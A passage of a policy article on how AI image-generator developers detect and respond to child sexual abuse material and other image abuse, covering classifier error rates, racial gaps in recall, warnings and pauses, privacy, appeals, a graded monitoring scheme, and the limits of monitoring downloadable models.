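Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and Newsroom America gives one result from each. At fal, which runs image and video models for other businesses, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. That is far above 0.9%, partly because counting only high-confidence flags raises precision, though it also leaves more abuse unflagged. Even at 72%, up to 28 of every 100 automatic bans could be wrong.

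The video company invideo AI reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This only approximates precision, because staff may have handled some real violations in other ways. SafetyKit, which makes moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. That figure is recall, which doesn't measure how many innocent cartoons the classifier would flag.

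ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) praises the model card for explaining that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. (ROOST makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI on the launch.) On a test set in which half of the images were abusive, the imaginary classifier above would have a precision of 99.9% instead of 0.9%.

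#### Which children it misses

The classifier flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images that the test data tagged as showing a Black person, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as Black, roughly two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups. ROOST adds that the classifier also performed worse on images of the youngest children.

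Rodriguez and colleagues warn that abuse of Black children may be more likely to go undetected if the test set resembles real cases. They also object to using US racial categories, which don't measure physical appearance. None of the other companies had published a model card, so it is unknown whether their classifiers do better.

OpenAI could lower the flagging threshold to catch more of the missed images, but doing so for everyone would also produce more false positives. Lowering it only for pictures of Black people would require software to guess the race of everyone pictured, and might expose innocent Black families to more wrongful flags. Better training data would avoid that choice, though OpenAI depends on other organisations for it. Until the gap closes, a developer shouldn't treat a low score as proof that a reported image is harmless.

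### Warnings and 24-hour pauses

OpenAI also added a response short of a ban. When a user tries to find abuse material, ChatGPT interrupts with a warning that explains the consequences and directs the user to help. OpenAI removes the flagged conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, though the user can still reach specialist support. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

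This seems gentler than OpenAI's 2025 policy of immediately banning anyone who requested or uploaded CSAM. The two policies are compatible if the warning is for people looking for material and the ban is for those who upload it or try to generate it. A pause does much less damage than a ban when the flag is wrong, but it would be a poor response to someone who has just uploaded evidence of abuse, because it gives that person a day's notice. If the provider has reported a conversation and must preserve it, it can remove the conversation from the user's screen but can't destroy it.

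OpenAI designed the warnings with advice from child protection charities and from academics who have evaluated such messages. It can measure and publish the share of ChatGPT users who try again within a month of a warning. A lower share than before would be encouraging, but some users might have moved to another product.

### The arguments over closer monitoring

The best reason to monitor accounts is that some users try repeatedly to make harmful images, and only an account's history shows their earlier attempts. The people depicted may never see the pictures, so the developer can't rely on them to make reports. A child in an uploaded photograph may be suffering abuse now, and the developer may hold the only evidence. Bans also achieve little unless the developer keeps enough information to recognise people who return under new names, as OpenAI's investigators try to do.

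#### Privacy

The 100,000 harmless pictures in the example are the ones that most resemble abuse, so they will include family bath photos, medical pictures and adults' private nudes. The innocent users whose pictures are seen by a stranger are therefore often those with the most to lose from it. This weakens a common defence of monitoring, which is that software does most of the checking and people see only what it flags.

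Stored records are also useful to other people. OpenAI published its retention periods while resisting demands for user data from the New York Times, which was suing it. Thieves and abusive employees could want the same records. A second automatic check before human review reduces how much user content staff see, and early deletion leaves fewer records for others to obtain. Neither measure justifies collecting data the developer has no plan to use.

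#### Wrongful accusation

A father might upload a photo of his toddler's rash and ask an image generator to improve the lighting so that a doctor can see it, and a classifier might flag the picture. If the company bans him, he may lose years of unrelated work. If it reports him, he may face a police investigation that an apology won't undo.

Human review before any accusation would prevent many such mistakes, but not all, because US law requires providers to report *apparent* CSAM promptly and reviewers can't question the family. Their report should state whether a person viewed the image, what the surrounding conversation was about and which facts suggest innocence. The father also needs a way to challenge the ban. OpenAI's 2025 account of its immediate bans does not mention an appeal process.

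#### Art, research and survivors

An illustrator working for a war museum will set off violence checks repeatedly. If those flags put her account at risk, she may drop the subject or leave the product. The developer loses little by being lenient here, because a gory picture of an invented adult harms no one depicted. It can block the picture if its rules require that and take no action against her account.

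Safety researchers need more leeway than other users because their work involves repeatedly trying to generate forbidden content. A developer can let them register an account and describe their test in advance, but registration doesn't make it legal to test for CSAM.

Monitoring can also flag victims of abuse. Someone who writes to a chatbot about her own childhood abuse may use many of the same words as someone seeking abuse material, and responding with a warning about the consequences would be cruel. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly commissioned the Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety, to produce guidance on responding to such disclosures. When a flag is based on text alone, providers should read the text carefully before penalizing the user.

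#### Harm to reviewers

Closer monitoring means more employees look at images of abuse. Classifiers can reduce this burden by sorting cases, and Rodriguez and colleagues list protecting investigators as one benefit of using them. Software can also blur an image until the reviewer chooses to see it, and hash matching can identify many known images without anyone viewing them again.

These measures reduce each reviewer's exposure, but lowering the flagging threshold can still raise the total across all reviewers. If a feature produces more suspected abuse than the company can safely review, the company should restrict the feature. Banning users automatically would spare the reviewers, but it would also ban every user the classifier wrongly flags.

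### Graded monitoring

These arguments favour close monitoring for CSAM and intimate image abuse and very little for gore, and the scheme below reflects this. Its numbers are suggestions for developers to adjust after measuring their own error rates.

| Evidence | Effect on the account | Who looks |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Nobody; software counts prompts and samples pictures without names |
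| Flags for gore showing invented adults | The picture is blocked if the rules forbid it; very rapid attempts are slowed | Nobody reads the account history |
| Three flags in 30 days for hate or for degrading real people | A warning | A reviewer reads the flagged requests |
| One strong flag, or three weaker ones, for a sexual image of a real adult | Photo editing is paused for up to 24 hours | A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversations |
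| Confirmed intimate image abuse or a credible threat | Suspension | A second reviewer checks the decision and the related history |
| A hash match or another strong sign of CSAM | An immediate pause, then suspension and a report if confirmed | Authorised specialists only |

A flag should count against an account only if something in the request or the upload supports it. If a user submits a harmless prompt for a workshop poster and only the check on the finished picture flags a problem, the generator is probably at fault, and the flag should be counted in the system's figures instead. Otherwise, the users who encounter the developer's faults most often would also be the most likely to lose their accounts.

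Flags for lesser harms should expire, and in this scheme they do so after 30 days. Without an expiry date, an innocent user who makes many pictures will eventually collect three. At the false positive rate in the example, someone who makes 3,000 pictures over several years would get three wrong flags on average.

#### Notice and appeal

When the developer restricts an account, it should tell the user which rule is at issue, which request led to the decision, how long the restriction lasts and whether a person read the conversation. It can delay the notice if the police ask it to, or if telling the user could endanger a child.

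Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal, and three days is a reasonable limit for deciding it if the account is suspended. The user should be able to add context, such as the doctor's request for a photo of the rash. If the appeal succeeds, the developer should restore the account and erase the flag, so that the same mistake doesn't count towards a later suspension. If the developer reported the user to anyone, it should tell them that the appeal succeeded.

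#### Access limits and published figures

Reviewers should see the flagged conversation first and open the rest of the history only if they record a reason. The system should log every time someone views a user's account, and a separate team should inspect those logs. The developer should not use the material for advertising or general model training.

The developer should publish how many accounts it flagged, what share of flags reviewers confirmed, how many accounts it suspended and how many appeals succeeded, so that outsiders can judge whether the monitoring is proportionate. It should also publish recall for different groups of people, as OpenAI did for its classifier.

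Successful appeals understate the number of wrongful suspensions, because many wrongly suspended users don't pursue an appeal. Suppose a company suspends 10,000 accounts and 90 users win their appeals, for an error rate of 0.9% based on appeals alone. If a second team re-examines 400 of those suspensions chosen at random and finds that 20 were wrong, the better estimate is 5%, or about 500 accounts.

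### Apps built on someone else's model

When people use a generator through another company's app, the model's developer may see only that the requests came from that app. It then can't tell whether 200 forbidden requests came from one user or from 200. If it cuts off the app, every innocent customer loses the service.

App makers can solve this problem by sending a stable identifier for each user. OpenAI suggests making it by hashing an email address or username. A random code is safer, because anyone who has a person's email address can hash it the same way and look for a match. Only the app maker should hold the table that links codes to customers.

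If OpenAI detects an attempt to upload or generate CSAM, it notifies the app maker so that the maker can ban the user. If an app has a persistent problem and its maker doesn't act, OpenAI bans the maker. This is sensible for a company with a safety team, but at a very small firm the notice may go unread over a weekend. App makers should have to name a contact for these notices before they enable photo editing.

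OpenAI makes customers who choose reduced storage responsible for their users' compliance with its policies and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires. A company that has asked its supplier to keep no logs therefore needs enough records of its own to investigate a complaint.

The volume of images to review is usually manageable. At the error rates in the example, an app that makes 100,000 pictures a month would have about one abusive image and 100 wrong flags, which one person could check in under an hour. Expertise is harder to find. OpenAI's classifier is open only to organisations that can review flagged material and report it to NCMEC. OpenAI requires a separate request for each check because the interfaces that generate replies don't return the classifier's score. ROOST's free tool, Coop, provides the review queue, the reporting link and an appeals system, but not a trained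 reviewer.

A user can also spread requests over several apps, so that each company sees only one weak flag and none sees the pattern. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a Tech Coalition programme in which companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation. Sharing signals makes repeat abusers easier to find, but it also spreads mistakes from one company to another. A company that receives a signal should treat it as a reason to review its own evidence, and a company that reverses a ban should withdraw the signal it sent.

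### Models the developer can't observe

None of this works for a model that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer receives no prompts or pictures and has no accounts to suspend. It could ship the model with a built-in check or a program that reports misuse, but a user with access to the code can remove either. The developer would then mostly be monitoring people who don't misuse the model, since they have little reason to remove the reporting program.

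The developer of a downloadable model can still monitor what happens in public. It can take complaints, search model-sharing sites for versions retrained to make sexual images, and ask the sites to remove them. Companies that host the model for paying customers can monitor its use much as they would with any other service, and the licence can require them to. When an image reaches a social network, the network can use hash matching and act on removal requests, whatever software made the image.

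These measures come late, and a developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it, so most of the protection has to come before release. The developer can first offer the model only as a hosted service and monitor it for months to learn what people try to make. If users keep turning photographs of strangers into nudes, and the fixes depend on checks that a downloader could delete, the developer should withhold the photo-editing version from release. The trial will probably underestimate the danger, because people who want forbidden pictures have a reason to wait for the download.
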